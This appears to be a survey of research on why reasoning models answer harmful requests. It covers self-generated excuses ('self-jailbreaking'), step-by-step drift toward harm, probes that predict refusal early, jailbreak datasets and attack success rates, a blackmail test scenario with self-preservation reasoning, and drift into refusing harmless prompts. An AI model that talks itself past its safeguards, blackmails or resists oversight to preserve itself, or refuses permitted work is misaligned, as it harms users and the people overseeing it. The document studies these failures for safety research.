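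The perceived-harm score itself is hard to interpret because it depends on how the researchers build the direction. Harmful requests scored as safe in both s1.1-7B and Qwen when Yong and Bach averaged activations over the response, but as very unsafe when they averaged over the prompt. The changes within the trace are more dependable, because both versions of the direction show perceived harm dropping at the excuses, most clearly at sentences 6 and 22. However, sentence 22, which restricts the site to education, satire or parody, comes after the model has started planning its answer, so at least that drop is too late to explain why the model decided to help.

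### Replacing the excuse

A single trace can't separate the effect of an excuse from the effect of everything around it. Yong and Bach therefore ran a controlled comparison on 102 cases from s1.1-7B that they had annotated by hand:

1. They let the model write its trace until GPT-5 identified a sentence as an excuse.
2. They went back to the start of that sentence and had the model write it again, repeating this until the new sentence was not an excuse.
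3. They measured how much compliance and perceived harm changed across the original sentence, and how much they changed across its replacement.

Everything before the sentence stayed the same, so the earlier reasoning can't explain the difference. The table gives the average changes, followed by a breakdown of the original excuses by type.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
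|---|---|---|
| Original excuse | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Replacement without an excuse | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |
| *Type of excuse* | | |
| Good intent | +2.8 ± 0.7 | −4.1 ± 0.5 |
| Hypothetical request | +4.4 ± 0.9 | −3.5 ± 0.6 |
| Supposed benefit | +3.2 ± 0.8 | −3.3 ± 0.4 |
| Legal exception | +2.6 ± 0.9 | −1.9 ± 0.3 |
| Educational purpose | +3.5 ± 0.7 | −3.1 ± 0.5 |
| Fiction | +2.9 ± 1.0 | −3.0 ± 0.6 |

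The replacements had almost no effect, while every type of excuse raised compliance and lowered perceived harm. Legal exceptions lowered perceived harm the least, which makes sense because a scam is no less harmful where it is legal.

The model wrote the replacements itself, which is a strength of the design. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that handwritten sentences inserted into a reasoning trace did little to change what a model went on to do, while sentences the model had produced at that point in the trace had larger and more consistent effects.

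Yong and Bach measured the activation at the end of a sentence, which reflects the sentence that the model has just written. A sentence about students and education will probably register as less harmful than one about planning the site, whether or not it affects the answer. Because Yong and Bach compared only activations, they didn't show that excuses cause harmful answers. Showing this would require letting the model continue from both versions many times and comparing how often it refuses.

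Macar and colleagues ran the longer kind of test on a different behaviour. They gave four reasoning models a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone, and collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each model. They cut the traces at each sentence and generated 100 continuations. A model often repeats a removed idea later, so they kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. They compared the final outcomes with and without the idea using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

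Many of the traces included statements about self-preservation, such as the model putting its own survival first. These statements were easy to remove, and doing so changed the outcomes by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, even though they look like the motive for the blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more influence. A reason in a trace can therefore seem decisive but have almost no effect on the outcome. Excuses for answering harmful requests may matter more, but the activation changes alone can't show whether they do.

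Some evidence connects the trace to the answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that steering a reasoning model's activations towards compliance produced compliance in only 39–43% of cases. When the model also wrote a new trace under steering, the figure rose to 94%. With steering off but that compliant trace kept, the model still complied 48% of the time. The trace clearly accounts for some of the effect, but a compliant trace contains plans and partial answers as well as excuses, so the result can't show how much the excuses contribute.

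### Steering after the excuse

Yong and Bach also tried to undo the effect of the excuse. In the same 102 cases, they let s1.1-7B write its excuse and then added the perceived-harm direction to its activations at every layer. Without this steering, about 90% of the answers gave an accurate outline of what the user had asked for. The model refused more often as they strengthened the steering. Steering against the compliance direction also increased refusals.

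In another version, Yong and Bach matched the steering to the drop in perceived harm at each layer. If the score at a layer was −0.8, they steered by +0.8, scaled down to a tenth to keep the text fluent. On the website request, the model wrote that the user might be planning something illegal, and it refused. They illustrate this version with only that response.

The steering result shows that the model can still be made to refuse after it writes an excuse, but it is weaker evidence that the excuse caused the answer. Arditi and colleagues could make chat models refuse even harmless requests by adding a refusal direction, so a strong enough push towards "harmful" might produce a refusal whatever the trace contains. Running the same steering on harmless requests would show whether it restores the model's judgement or just makes it refuse more. The version matched to the size of the drop comes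 closer to reversing the excuse's effect, and would be more convincing with results from all 102 cases.

### A broader definition of self-jailbreak

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a separate group, reached a similar diagnosis and gave it nearly the same name. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, they use "Self-Jailbreak" for cases where a model recognises that a request is harmful but overrides that judgement later in its reasoning. They contrast it with harm misidentification, where the model never recognises the harm.

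They divided each trace into three stages: noticing the risk, analysing it, and choosing how to respond. They then gave reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset that covers thousands of jailbreak tactics. They used Llama Guard to classify the final responses and a large Qwen model to check whether the reasoning model had identified the risk in its trace. Self-jailbreak accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, and for 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1.

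These figures are much higher than the 20–60% that Yong and Bach found, mainly because the categories are different. Mao and colleagues sort self-jailbreaks into three types. In benign reframing, the model reinterprets the user's intent as harmless, which covers most of what Yong and Bach count as an excuse. In "warning", the model assumes that it can answer safely if it adds a disclaimer. In logical fallacies, the model reaches a mistaken conclusion because of complicated or contradictory conditions in the prompt.

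| Model | Benign reframing | Warning | Logical fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.9% | 57.0% | 2.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 39.2% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.9% | 57.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.6% | 58.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.9% | 59.0% | 4.2% |

Warnings are the largest group for every model, and they match none of Yong and Bach's types. A model that plans to answer with a disclaimer hasn't concluded that the request is innocent. The two studies' results are much closer when these cases are left out. For DeepSeek-R1, benign reframing makes up 0.937 × 0.409 = 38% of all unsafe answers, well within the range of 20–60%. The comparison is rough because the prompts, models and judges all differ. Some responses would also fit more than one type. In the trace about the website, for example, s1.1-7B invents an educational purpose and then plans to stress that the site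 is illegal.

The prompts also differ. Yong and Bach's definition excludes cases where the user tries to deceive the model, while WildJailbreak contains many such attempts. When a prompt already describes a fictional setting, a model that calls the request fiction is accepting the user's excuse. Mao and colleagues' results therefore show that models often override their own recognition of harm, but they don't show that models do this without a deceptive prompt.

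Mao and colleagues also didn't compare models before and after reasoning training. R1 and the Qwen3 models had all gone through some safety training, so the pattern isn't limited to models without it. R1 also wrote the traces that s1.1 learned from. Neither study tests this, but fine-tuning on R1's solutions to science problems might pass on its general way of reasoning, including how it handles harmful requests, even though the excuses never appear in the data.

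To check their automatic judge, Mao and colleagues compared its labels with those of two human experts. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.85 for self-jailbreak and slightly higher for safety. The experts also reviewed how 200 traces were divided into stages and found the division correct more than 90% of the time. Most disagreements were about where analysing the risk ended and choosing a response began. This boundary matters because an excuse can only cause a decision if it comes before it.

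### Compliance without excuses, and excuses without compliance

Excuses leave many of the failures unexplained. Attacks on s1.1-7B succeeded 80.2% of the time, and at most 60% of the successful attacks came with an excuse. At least 0.802 × 0.4 = 32% of the requests therefore got a harmful answer with no detected excuse in the trace. The starting model complied with fewer than 5% of requests. GPT-5 missed too few excuses in the hand-labelled traces to account for the difference. Reasoning training must have made s1.1-7B more willing to comply even when it writes no excuse. Yong and Bach acknowledge that self-jailbreaking explains only some of the failures.

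In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a written set of principles that included avoiding harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward both these versions and the original model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. By the end of training, both gave harmful answers at about the same rate. However, the models trained on the principles gave 92% of their harmful answers after arguing that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model, which often treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem.

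This training rewarded harmful answers directly, so it is a poor stand-in for fine-tuning on harmless reasoning data. It still shows that a model can learn to comply without learning to make excuses. It also hints that a model with firmly trained rules writes more excuses because it has more to explain away. If so, frequent excuses could be a sign of stronger safety training.

A model can also write an excuse in its trace and still refuse. After Yong and Bach added 50 safety examples to s1.1-7B's training data, the model refused nearly all StrongReject requests, but about 37% of its safe responses still had self-jailbreaking in the trace. Its compliance score, measured before the trace, had also fallen. An excuse seems to lead to a harmful answer mainly when the model is already inclined to comply.

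The projections, the replacement test and the steering all centre on s1.1-7B, and the main evaluation limited traces to 500 tokens. The excuses appeared in all nine models, but larger models, or models with thousands of tokens to reconsider, may respond to them differently.

Timing is the hardest problem for the view that excuses cause compliance. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) studied models that were given a hint about the answer to a question and then justified that answer without mentioning the hint. Before the model had written any of its trace, probes on its activations could predict this behavior about as well as a small GPT-5 model that read the whole trace. Those questions were not harmful requests, but *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that the choice between refusing and complying also forms near the end of the prompt. If that holds for s1.1-7B,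 many of its excuses would justify an answer it was already likely to give.

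## How harm builds up from step to step

Excuses explain only some of the lost refusals. A broader explanation is step-level drift, in which a model may begin cautiously and then move towards compliance over many small steps, none of which decides the outcome alone. Researchers look for drift by dividing traces into steps and scoring or labelling each one.

### Scoring each step

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChain*, measured how harmful each step was in traces from two models. One was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the other was STAR-1-7B, the same model after fine-tuning on about 1,000 safety examples. They worked as follows:

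1. They gave both models harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and split each trace wherever the model had left a blank line.
2. GPT-4o rated every step separately, from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (clearly harmful).
3. They kept only traces whose opening steps scored 2 or less and whose final answer Llama Guard 3 judged harmful.
4. They rescaled the position of each step to between 0.1 and 1.0, so that they could average traces of different lengths.

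In both models, the early steps often averaged below 1.5 and the final steps often exceeded 4.0. Zhu and colleagues call this the "snowball effect" and attribute it to safety data that contain only flawless reasoning. When they scored the STAR-1 training traces the same way, the scores stayed low throughout. A model trained on such traces never sees a mistake followed by a correction. Qi and colleagues gave a similar explanation for older chat models.

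Reasoning can also drift from helpfulness toward refusal, even when the prompt is harmless. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how helpful each step was on harmless prompts, and kept traces that began helpfully but ended in a refusal. Helpfulness scores started above 4.5 and often fell below 2.0 in the second half.

The average can rise steadily even when each individual trace changes abruptly. Suppose every trace jumps straight from 1 to 5, and the jump is equally likely at each of ten positions. By the third position, 30% of the traces have jumped, so the average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2. By the eighth, it is 4.2.

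*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead scores a trace at every token, using Qwen3Guard-Stream, a classifier that judges everything up to that point. A trace counts as unsafe once the classifier has flagged two tokens in a row. On 2,935 partial traces, GPT-4o agreed with 94.2% of the classifier's flags, but the classifier missed 904 traces, about a third of those GPT-4o labeled unsafe. Measurements of where harm begins therefore depend on the judge, just as attack success rates do.

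### What each sentence contributes

*HarmThoughts* labels each sentence by its role in moving the model towards or away from harmful help, which a harm score doesn't show. It uses 16 labels in six groups. The benchmark has 56,931 sentences in 1,018 traces from four models: OpenThinker-7B, two of DeepSeek's distilled models and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

| Role | What the sentences do | Share of sentences |
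|---|---|---|
| Disabling safety | Override an impulse to refuse, recast the request as permissible, or add an empty disclaimer | 2.9% |
| Enabling compliance | Assume good intent or adopt a persona | 2.1% |
| Executing harm | Divide up the task, supply harmful knowledge, check it, or work around obstacles | 60.5% |
| Concealing harm | Suggest ways to avoid detection | 3.5% |
| Preserving safety | Note a risk, cite a rule, or offer a safer alternative | 8.5% |
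| Neutral | Consider the user's intent, weigh the ethics without deciding, or add filler | 22.6% |

Most of the text in these traces is the harmful work. Sentences that disable safety or enable compliance make up only 5%, or fewer than three per trace. A single one could still have a large effect, so the proportions are weak evidence of influence.

Eight people, working in two groups, labelled the first 691 sentences, from 13 traces. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full set, using the human labels as examples. The proportions of its labels were close to those in the human sample, but that doesn't show that the individual labels are right.

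To see how the benchmark's traces reach harmful content, the researchers examined the five sentences before and after the first one that carries out harm. Twelve traces never reached such a sentence. About 70% of the rest reached it with no warning, excuse or override in the five sentences before. In the others, the model wrote a warning and dropped it, wrote a sentence that disabled safety or enabled compliance, or did both. About 25% of the traces from the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 16% of those from OpenThinker-7B included a disabling or enabling sentence on the way to harm.

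The 70% figure is some evidence against the idea that harm usually builds up gradually, but it may exaggerate how abrupt the change is. The measure doesn't count an excuse that comes six sentences before the entry point. It also treats dividing a harmful task into parts as entry, which can happen before the trace contains anything dangerous.

One hand-labelled trace, from QwQ-32B, shows a direct entry. The user asked for a phone scam script. The model restated the request and started planning the scam in its third sentence. It did not suggest that the script was fictional and educational, or that the user might be a writer, until sentences 32 and 33 of 47. The excuse may have helped the model finish the script, but it does not explain why the model started, because much of the content was already worked out by then.

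### Real warnings and empty disclaimers

The same sentence can preserve safety or disable it, depending on what follows. *HarmThoughts* classifies "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" as "risk acknowledgement", which preserves safety, if a refusal follows. If harmful help follows, the sentence is "performative safety", which disables it. A real warning gives the model a reason to stop, whereas an empty disclaimer makes it seem acceptable to continue, as in the many cases where Mao and colleagues found models planning to answer with a warning attached.

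The full definitions are less strict than this example. A sentence counts as "performative safety" only if the model has already decided to answer. If it notes a risk and leaves the matter open, it counts as a risk acknowledgement, even in a harmful trace. This helps explain why the benchmark contains 2,919 risk acknowledgements and only 678 instances of performative safety. The average trace has nearly three risk acknowledgements.

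Claude labelled each sentence with the whole trace as input, including the ending, so any link between empty disclaimers and harmful outcomes is partly a result of the labelling. A monitor that reads a trace as the model writes it doesn't have the ending, and may be unable to tell the two kinds of warning apart. Distinguishing the roles is hard even in finished traces. Linear probes on the models' activations had an average F1 score above 0.85 when separating harmful sentences from safe ones, but no more than about 0.50 across all 16 labels.

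### A formal definition of drift

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models*, describe drift as a series of small deviations, none of which need break the safety policy by itself. They define path drift as a case where

δ(r₁) + δ(r₂) + … + δ(rₙ) < τ, and the output is unsafe

Here δ(rᵢ) is 1 if step i departs from safe reasoning and is therefore flagged, and 0 otherwise. The tolerance threshold τ applies to the total number of flagged steps, so a trace can contain a few and still count as path drift. If τ is 3, a trace with 2 flagged steps out of 20 and a harmful answer counts, and a monitor that raises the alarm at three flagged steps would miss it. A trace with 12 flagged steps doesn't count because it exceeds the threshold, even though far more of its steps depart from safe reasoning.

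The formula describes failures that a step-by-step check misses, which is not quite the same as harm building up. It doesn't account for the order of the steps, and a trace with no flagged steps still fits it if the answer is unsafe. Depending on τ, the formula may also exclude many of the traces behind Zhu and colleagues' curve, because the last steps of those traces were often plainly harmful.

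Huang and colleagues describe three behavioural signs of drift. The model commits in the first person to completing the task, which postpones any consideration of refusal. It reduces ethical concerns to a formality or drops them. It also accumulates details that make harmful content steadily more probable. They used prompts designed to cause these signs, so their results don't show how often drift follows a plain request.

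### Why recovery matters more than length

Long traces give a model more chances both to go wrong and to correct itself. A simple mathematical model shows how the two interact. All its numbers are assumed for illustration.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of slipping into a drifting state at each step of a trace, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, over 50 steps and 87% over 100. If the model never recovers, a long enough trace will almost certainly end in the drifting state.

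Now suppose that a drifting trace has a 6% chance of recovering at each step. If dₜ is the share of traces that are drifting after t steps, then

dₜ₊₁ = 0.94 × dₜ + 0.02 × (1 − dₜ)

The share d stops changing when recoveries balance slips, so 0.06 × d = 0.02 × (1 − d). This gives d = 2 / (2 + 6) = 25%. The table shows how the share varies with the recovery rate and trace length, with slips held at 2% per step.

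| Chance of recovery per step | Drifting after 50 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 52% | 63% | 67% |
| 6% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 12% | 14% | 14% | 14% |

Without recovery, doubling the length from 50 to 100 steps adds 23 percentage points to the share. With a 6% recovery rate, it adds almost nothing. Doubling the recovery rate to 12% cuts the share from 25% to 14%. The long-run share depends only on the ratio of the slip rate to the recovery rate. A model that reasons for longer isn't necessarily less safe if it can notice and correct its mistakes.

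Recovery helps less when users can read the trace. With a 6% recovery rate, only 25% of the 50-step traces are drifting at the end, but 64% contain a slip.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a similar model to study whether reasoning is valid, not whether it is safe. It treats reasoning as either good or bad after each step, with a "break" probability for new errors and a "repair" probability for corrections. It estimates both probabilities anew at every step from the text so far, which is more realistic than using fixed rates.

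*SafetyDrift* (2026) estimates how AI agents move between five levels of risk, using 285 records of their actions. An agent in the safe state had a 54% chance of staying there at the next step and a 32% chance of moving to mild risk. No agent left the worst state, "violated". That makes sense for actions an agent can't take back, such as exposing private data, whereas a model that drifts in its reasoning can still refuse.

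Fixed, independent probabilities also leave out the snowball account's central claim, that one slip makes further slips more likely or recovery less likely. Real traces seem to vary in this respect. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) inserted a flawed step halfway through a trace and tracked a safety-related direction in the activations. In some cases, the model built on the flawed step and the activations changed for many steps afterwards, while in others it acknowledged the step and soon returned to its original position.

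### How often models recover

Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, looked for signs of recovery in safe and unsafe responses. They labelled passages of each trace as questioning, safe, harmful or neutral. Questioning passages, such as those where the model asked itself whether the request broke a safety policy, were common in safe responses and almost absent from unsafe ones. They were also the most likely to be followed directly by a safe passage. This is only a correlation, since a model that is about to refuse may simply ask more of these questions.

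Just before such questions, the models assigned unusually high probability to one next token. Kim and colleagues interpret this as the point where a model commits to a line of reasoning and most needs a reminder. A simpler explanation may be that these questions often open with predictable stock phrases.

Zhang and colleagues measured recovery more directly. They collected unsafe traces that three models had written in response to WildJailbreak prompts, cut them at various lengths, and had the same models continue from there. The table shows how often the final answer was safe.

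| Model | After 50 tokens | After 250 tokens | After 750 tokens | After the full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 13.7% | 11.5% | 9.2% | 8.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.9% | 10.6% | 15.4% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.5% | 5.7% | 7.5% | 2.8% |

These rates are far below those in the illustration. If 10% of drifting traces recover over 50 steps and none relapse, the recovery rate is about 0.2% per step rather than 6%. With a 2% chance of slipping at each step, about 61% of traces would then be drifting after 50 steps, almost as many as with no recovery.

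The results also count against a gradual build-up of harm. If harm accumulated through the trace, the models should recover much more often after 50 tokens than after the full trace, but the difference is at most about 5 percentage points. Much of what leads the models to comply may already be present in the first 50 tokens, or in the prompt. The shortest opening Zhang and colleagues tested was 50 tokens, and their prompts had already led to unsafe traces, so the models might have answered many of them harmfully without being given any opening.

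In a related test, Zhu and colleagues had another model rewrite 150 traces in which R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had refused a request, adding a turn towards compliance. Each model under test then continued from the altered text. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave harmful answers in 74.7% of cases, STAR-1-7B in 54.7% and Qwen3-4B in 30.0%. The prompt alone is unlikely to explain R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's rate, because it had previously refused these requests. However, the inserted passages were deliberately malicious and may be harder to recover from than a model's own mistakes.

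### What the choice of traces hides

The main objection to the evidence for drift is that Zhu and colleagues kept only traces that started safe and ended in a harmful answer, so the average was almost bound to rise. If 900 traces start safe, the curve could look the same whether 450 or only 9 of them end in a harmful answer, because it leaves out the rest.

Zhu and colleagues' other results suggest that the curves describe a minority of responses. Attacks on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B succeeded for 28.5% of the plain harmful requests in WildJailbreak and 26.0% of the adversarial ones. For STAR-1-7B, the rates were 11.7% and 17.3%. Safety training therefore made harmful answers less common, but the traces that still ended in one showed the same rise.

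The mirror-image result on harmless prompts has the same weakness. Models may drift in both directions, but selecting traces by how they end could also produce both curves, even if the traces only fluctuate. Traces that end in harm will tend to show rising harm, and traces that end in a refusal will tend to show falling helpfulness.

*HarmThoughts* also selects traces by outcome. Of the 4,358 traces in its source, it sampled only from the 2,017 that earlier annotators had rated harmful or partly harmful. The other 2,341 may contain many of the same excuses, warnings and plans, followed by a refusal. Yong and Bach's safety-trained model often wrote excuses before refusing. Without the safe traces, we can't tell whether any sequence of labels makes harm more likely.

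Even a complete sample would not show that the steps cause the outcome. A model that was going to comply from the start would probably still restate the request, then make a plan, then fill in the details. GPT-4o rated each step separately, so the restatement would score as safe and the details as harmful. The labelling rules for *HarmThoughts* create part of this pattern, because they treat almost every opening sentence as a neutral assessment of the user's intent. Testing whether a step causes the outcome requires changing that step and letting the model continue, as Macar and colleagues did with blackmail.

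Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, gave about 41,000 prompts to each of 15 reasoning models and did not filter by outcome. Two judges scored the traces and answers from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles. A trace or answer counted as unsafe if its average score on any principle reached 4. Depending on the model, 0.02% to 3.05% of responses had an unsafe trace and a safe answer, while 0.03% to 1.69% had a safe trace and an unsafe answer.

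R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave a safe answer after an unsafe trace in 0.84% of its responses. On a separate set of about 2,000 prompts from the same sources, roughly 18% of the model's traces were unsafe. If the 0.84% also holds for that set, only about one unsafe trace in 20 ended in a safe answer. This agrees fairly well with the low recovery rates that Zhang and colleagues found, but it leaves out cases where a model drifts slightly and recovers before writing anything severe. Li and colleagues also scored each trace as a whole, so we can't tell from their figures how many unsafe traces began safely.

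## The view that the outcome is settled before the reasoning begins

Models rarely recovered from even the first 50 tokens of an unsafe trace, so the outcome may be settled very early, perhaps before they write anything. On this view, a model is already set to refuse or comply when it finishes processing the prompt, and the trace only fills in the response. That would explain why s1.1-7B scored higher on compliance than its starting model before writing a word, and why many of its harmful answers come without an excuse.

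### Predicting the outcome from the first token

The main evidence comes from *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, in which Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. They used 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones that look harmful. Four safety classifiers labelled each final answer, and a response counted as a refusal if at least three agreed. They then trained a probe to predict this label from the last layer's activation at the first token of the reasoning trace. For the probe, they enlarged the harmless set to 6,750 prompts, and they tested it on responses it had not seen in training.

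They report the results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen refusal a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen compliant response, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If the probe scores two refusals at 0.9 and 0.6, and two compliant responses at 0.7 and 0.2, the refusal scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

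The probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95. It was 0.90 to 0.97 when harmful and harmless prompts were pooled, so the lower range seems to come from testing the two kinds separately. If so, the probe detected more than whether a prompt was harmful. A classifier given only the text of the first token did little better than guessing, with pooled AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.60. The activation therefore carries information about the outcome that is missing from the token's text.

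Ri and colleagues trained separate probes at 20 positions from the start of the user's message to the end of the input. The probes were weak for most of the prompt and improved sharply at the last few positions. Once the reasoning trace began, activations from responses that ended in refusal became harder to tell apart from those that ended in compliance, then easier again towards the end of the trace. Five other models, including Qwen3-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern. Activations in mid-trace may mostly reflect whatever the model is writing about at that point, so the weaker separation there doesn't necessarily mean that the models reconsidered.

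Of the 2,500 harmful prompts, 2,000 came from the adversarial part of WildJailbreak and 500 from FORTRESS, a set of expert-written prompts about national security and public safety. The researchers chose these sets because the safer models refuse nearly all the requests in several standard tests, which leaves few harmful answers to study. Because most of the prompts were adversarial, the results may not carry over to the plain requests used to test s1.1.

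Choices unrelated to safety can be just as predictable. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, such as a search function. For two models on two benchmarks, probes predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.9 before the first token of the trace. Steering the activations towards the opposite choice changed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases at the strongest setting, while steering along an unrelated direction never changed it.

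The traces often justified the new choice. In one case, the user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song, but its only tool changed the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. With steering, it noted the same limitation but then justified setting the volume to 100. The excuses in harmful reasoning traces could arise in the same way.

### How far the start of a trace fixes the answer

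Ri and colleagues also measured how much the answer could still vary once a model had started reasoning. For each prompt they sampled eight traces, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of those eight answers that are refusals, then

continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q)

If six of the eight answers are refusals, q is 0.75 and the value is 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. The value is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Deciding each answer by a coin flip would give 0.875 on average rather than 1, because eight flips often split unevenly.

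In all four models, the average was already below 0.2 with only the first 20% of the trace fixed, and it fell further as more of it was fixed. The average would be 0.19 if, from every cut, the model either refused 95% of the time or complied 95% of the time. The start of a trace therefore largely determines whether the model refuses.

This doesn't show that the prompt has settled the outcome. If four of a prompt's eight traces always lead to refusal and the other four always lead to compliance, the continuation variance is zero, even though the prompt left both outcomes equally likely. The models also seem to have answered after each cut without reasoning further. A trace that gives eight compliant answers when cut at 20% and eight refusals when complete would have zero variance at both points, even though the outcome reversed in between.

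The same researchers looked for such reversals in the text. They took 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, sampled four traces for each, and had three commercial models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. They counted a switch between refusal and compliance as an apparent change of mind, and found at least one in 15% to 34% of traces, depending on the model.

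To test whether a change of mind had any effect, the researchers cut the trace just before and just after it, and sampled 100 final answers from each cut. They called the outcome locked if the refusal rate before the change was at most 5% or at least 95%. About 74% of the changes happened when the outcome was already locked. Between 71% and 92% of all changes had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. The rest moved it in the expected direction 87–98% of the time.

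These figures are good evidence that much of the apparent hesitation has little effect, but they may miss smaller effects. With 100 answers on each side, a rise in refusals from 50% to 60% would not normally be statistically significant. The outcome may also have become fixed earlier in the trace. Only the first-token probe and the finding that most prompts get the same majority outcome with reasoning switched off bear directly on what happens before the reasoning.

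### Opening sentences that decide the outcome

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) separated the effect of the prompt from that of the reasoning trace. They gave four models 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts, generated five traces for each prompt, and sampled five answers from each trace. A judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the prompt settled the outcome, the scores should vary little between traces, and fixing one trace should make little difference.

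| Model | Average standard deviation, prompt fixed | Average standard deviation, prompt and trace fixed |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace made the scores more consistent in every model, and Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that models do not decide solely before the reasoning. The averages exaggerate the effect, because small samples tend to have smaller standard deviations. If a model complied with a prompt 5% of the time whatever its trace contained, the average standard deviation of five answers would be about half that of 25.

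Individual prompts give stronger evidence. For one request about identity theft, R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote five traces. Two led to full compliance in all ten sampled answers, and the other three led to refusal every time. Chance variation between answers could hardly produce this split, so the difference must have come from the traces.

To find where the split occurred, the researchers selected prompts like this one, where the outcome depended heavily on the trace. They let the model continue from the prompt alone, then with the first sentence of the trace added, then the first two, and so on. The outcome often stopped varying after the first sentence in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but settled more gradually in gpt-oss-20b.

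The opening sentences that decide the outcome look very similar. On the identity theft request, all five began with "Okay". The two openings that described someone else asking the question had average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.07. Two others, in which the model wrote as if it were trying to work out the answer for itself, scored 0.87 and 0.98. The fifth was an exception, scoring only 0.18 even though it was also in the first person.

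The researchers then started R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces with the same sentences. The results were broadly similar, although this model complied more readily, and the fifth sentence scored 0.58. Both models learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so they may have picked up the same link between certain openings and compliance. Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't test R1 itself or a model with a different teacher, so they can't rule out that these openings would have the same effect in any reasoning model.

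If the link does come from the teacher, it suggests how harmless data could weaken refusals. Worked solutions naturally open with a first-person sentence that takes on the problem, and training on thousands of such traces could make a model more likely to open the same way on harmful requests. s1.1 also learned from R1's traces, but nobody seems to have measured how its opening sentences changed.

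These results suggest that the outcome is settled early, but not by the prompt alone, since a different first sentence in the trace can reverse the outcome for the same prompt. The results come from a minority of prompts, which the researchers selected because the trace affected the outcome. For many other prompts, every trace led to the same outcome, as the view predicts.

### A drop in the refusal signal at the first token

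Yang and colleagues place the failure at the first token of the trace. They compared three of DeepSeek's distilled models with chat models from the same families, using a refusal score that they built from the chat models. In each chat model they located about 200 attention heads, components that move information between tokens, that help to produce a refusal. They switched these heads off and used the resulting change in activations to find a refusal vector vₗ for each layer l. The score of token t is the average projection over all L layers:

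Sₜ = (h₁,ₜ · v₁ + … + h_L,ₜ · v_L) / L

Here hₗ,ₜ is the activation at layer l for token t. To check that the vectors also affect the distilled models, the researchers used them to steer two of these models on another set of harmful requests. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the attack success rate was 45% without steering, 21% with steering towards refusal and 75% with steering away from it.

On harmful prompts, the scores of the chat and reasoning models stayed fairly close until the end of the prompt. At the first generated token, the chat model's score remained high while the reasoning model's dropped sharply. The researchers measured how much the gap between the two scores widened at this point, relative to the average size of the scores:

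relative widening = (gap at first token − gap at end of prompt) / average size of the four scores

Suppose the chat model scores 10 at both positions, while the reasoning model drops from 9 to 1. The gap between them grows from 1 to 9, an increase of 8. The average size of the four scores is (10 + 10 + 9 + 1) / 4 = 7.5, so the relative widening is 8 / 7.5, or about 107%.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the first position affects the answer by forcing the trace to begin with the word "Safety" and letting the model continue as usual. The table shows the widening on 100 harmful prompts, and the attack success rate on StrongReject with and without the inserted word.

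| Model | Relative widening | Attack success rate | With one inserted word |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 189% | 37.4% | 4.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 20% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 100% | Not reported | Not reported |

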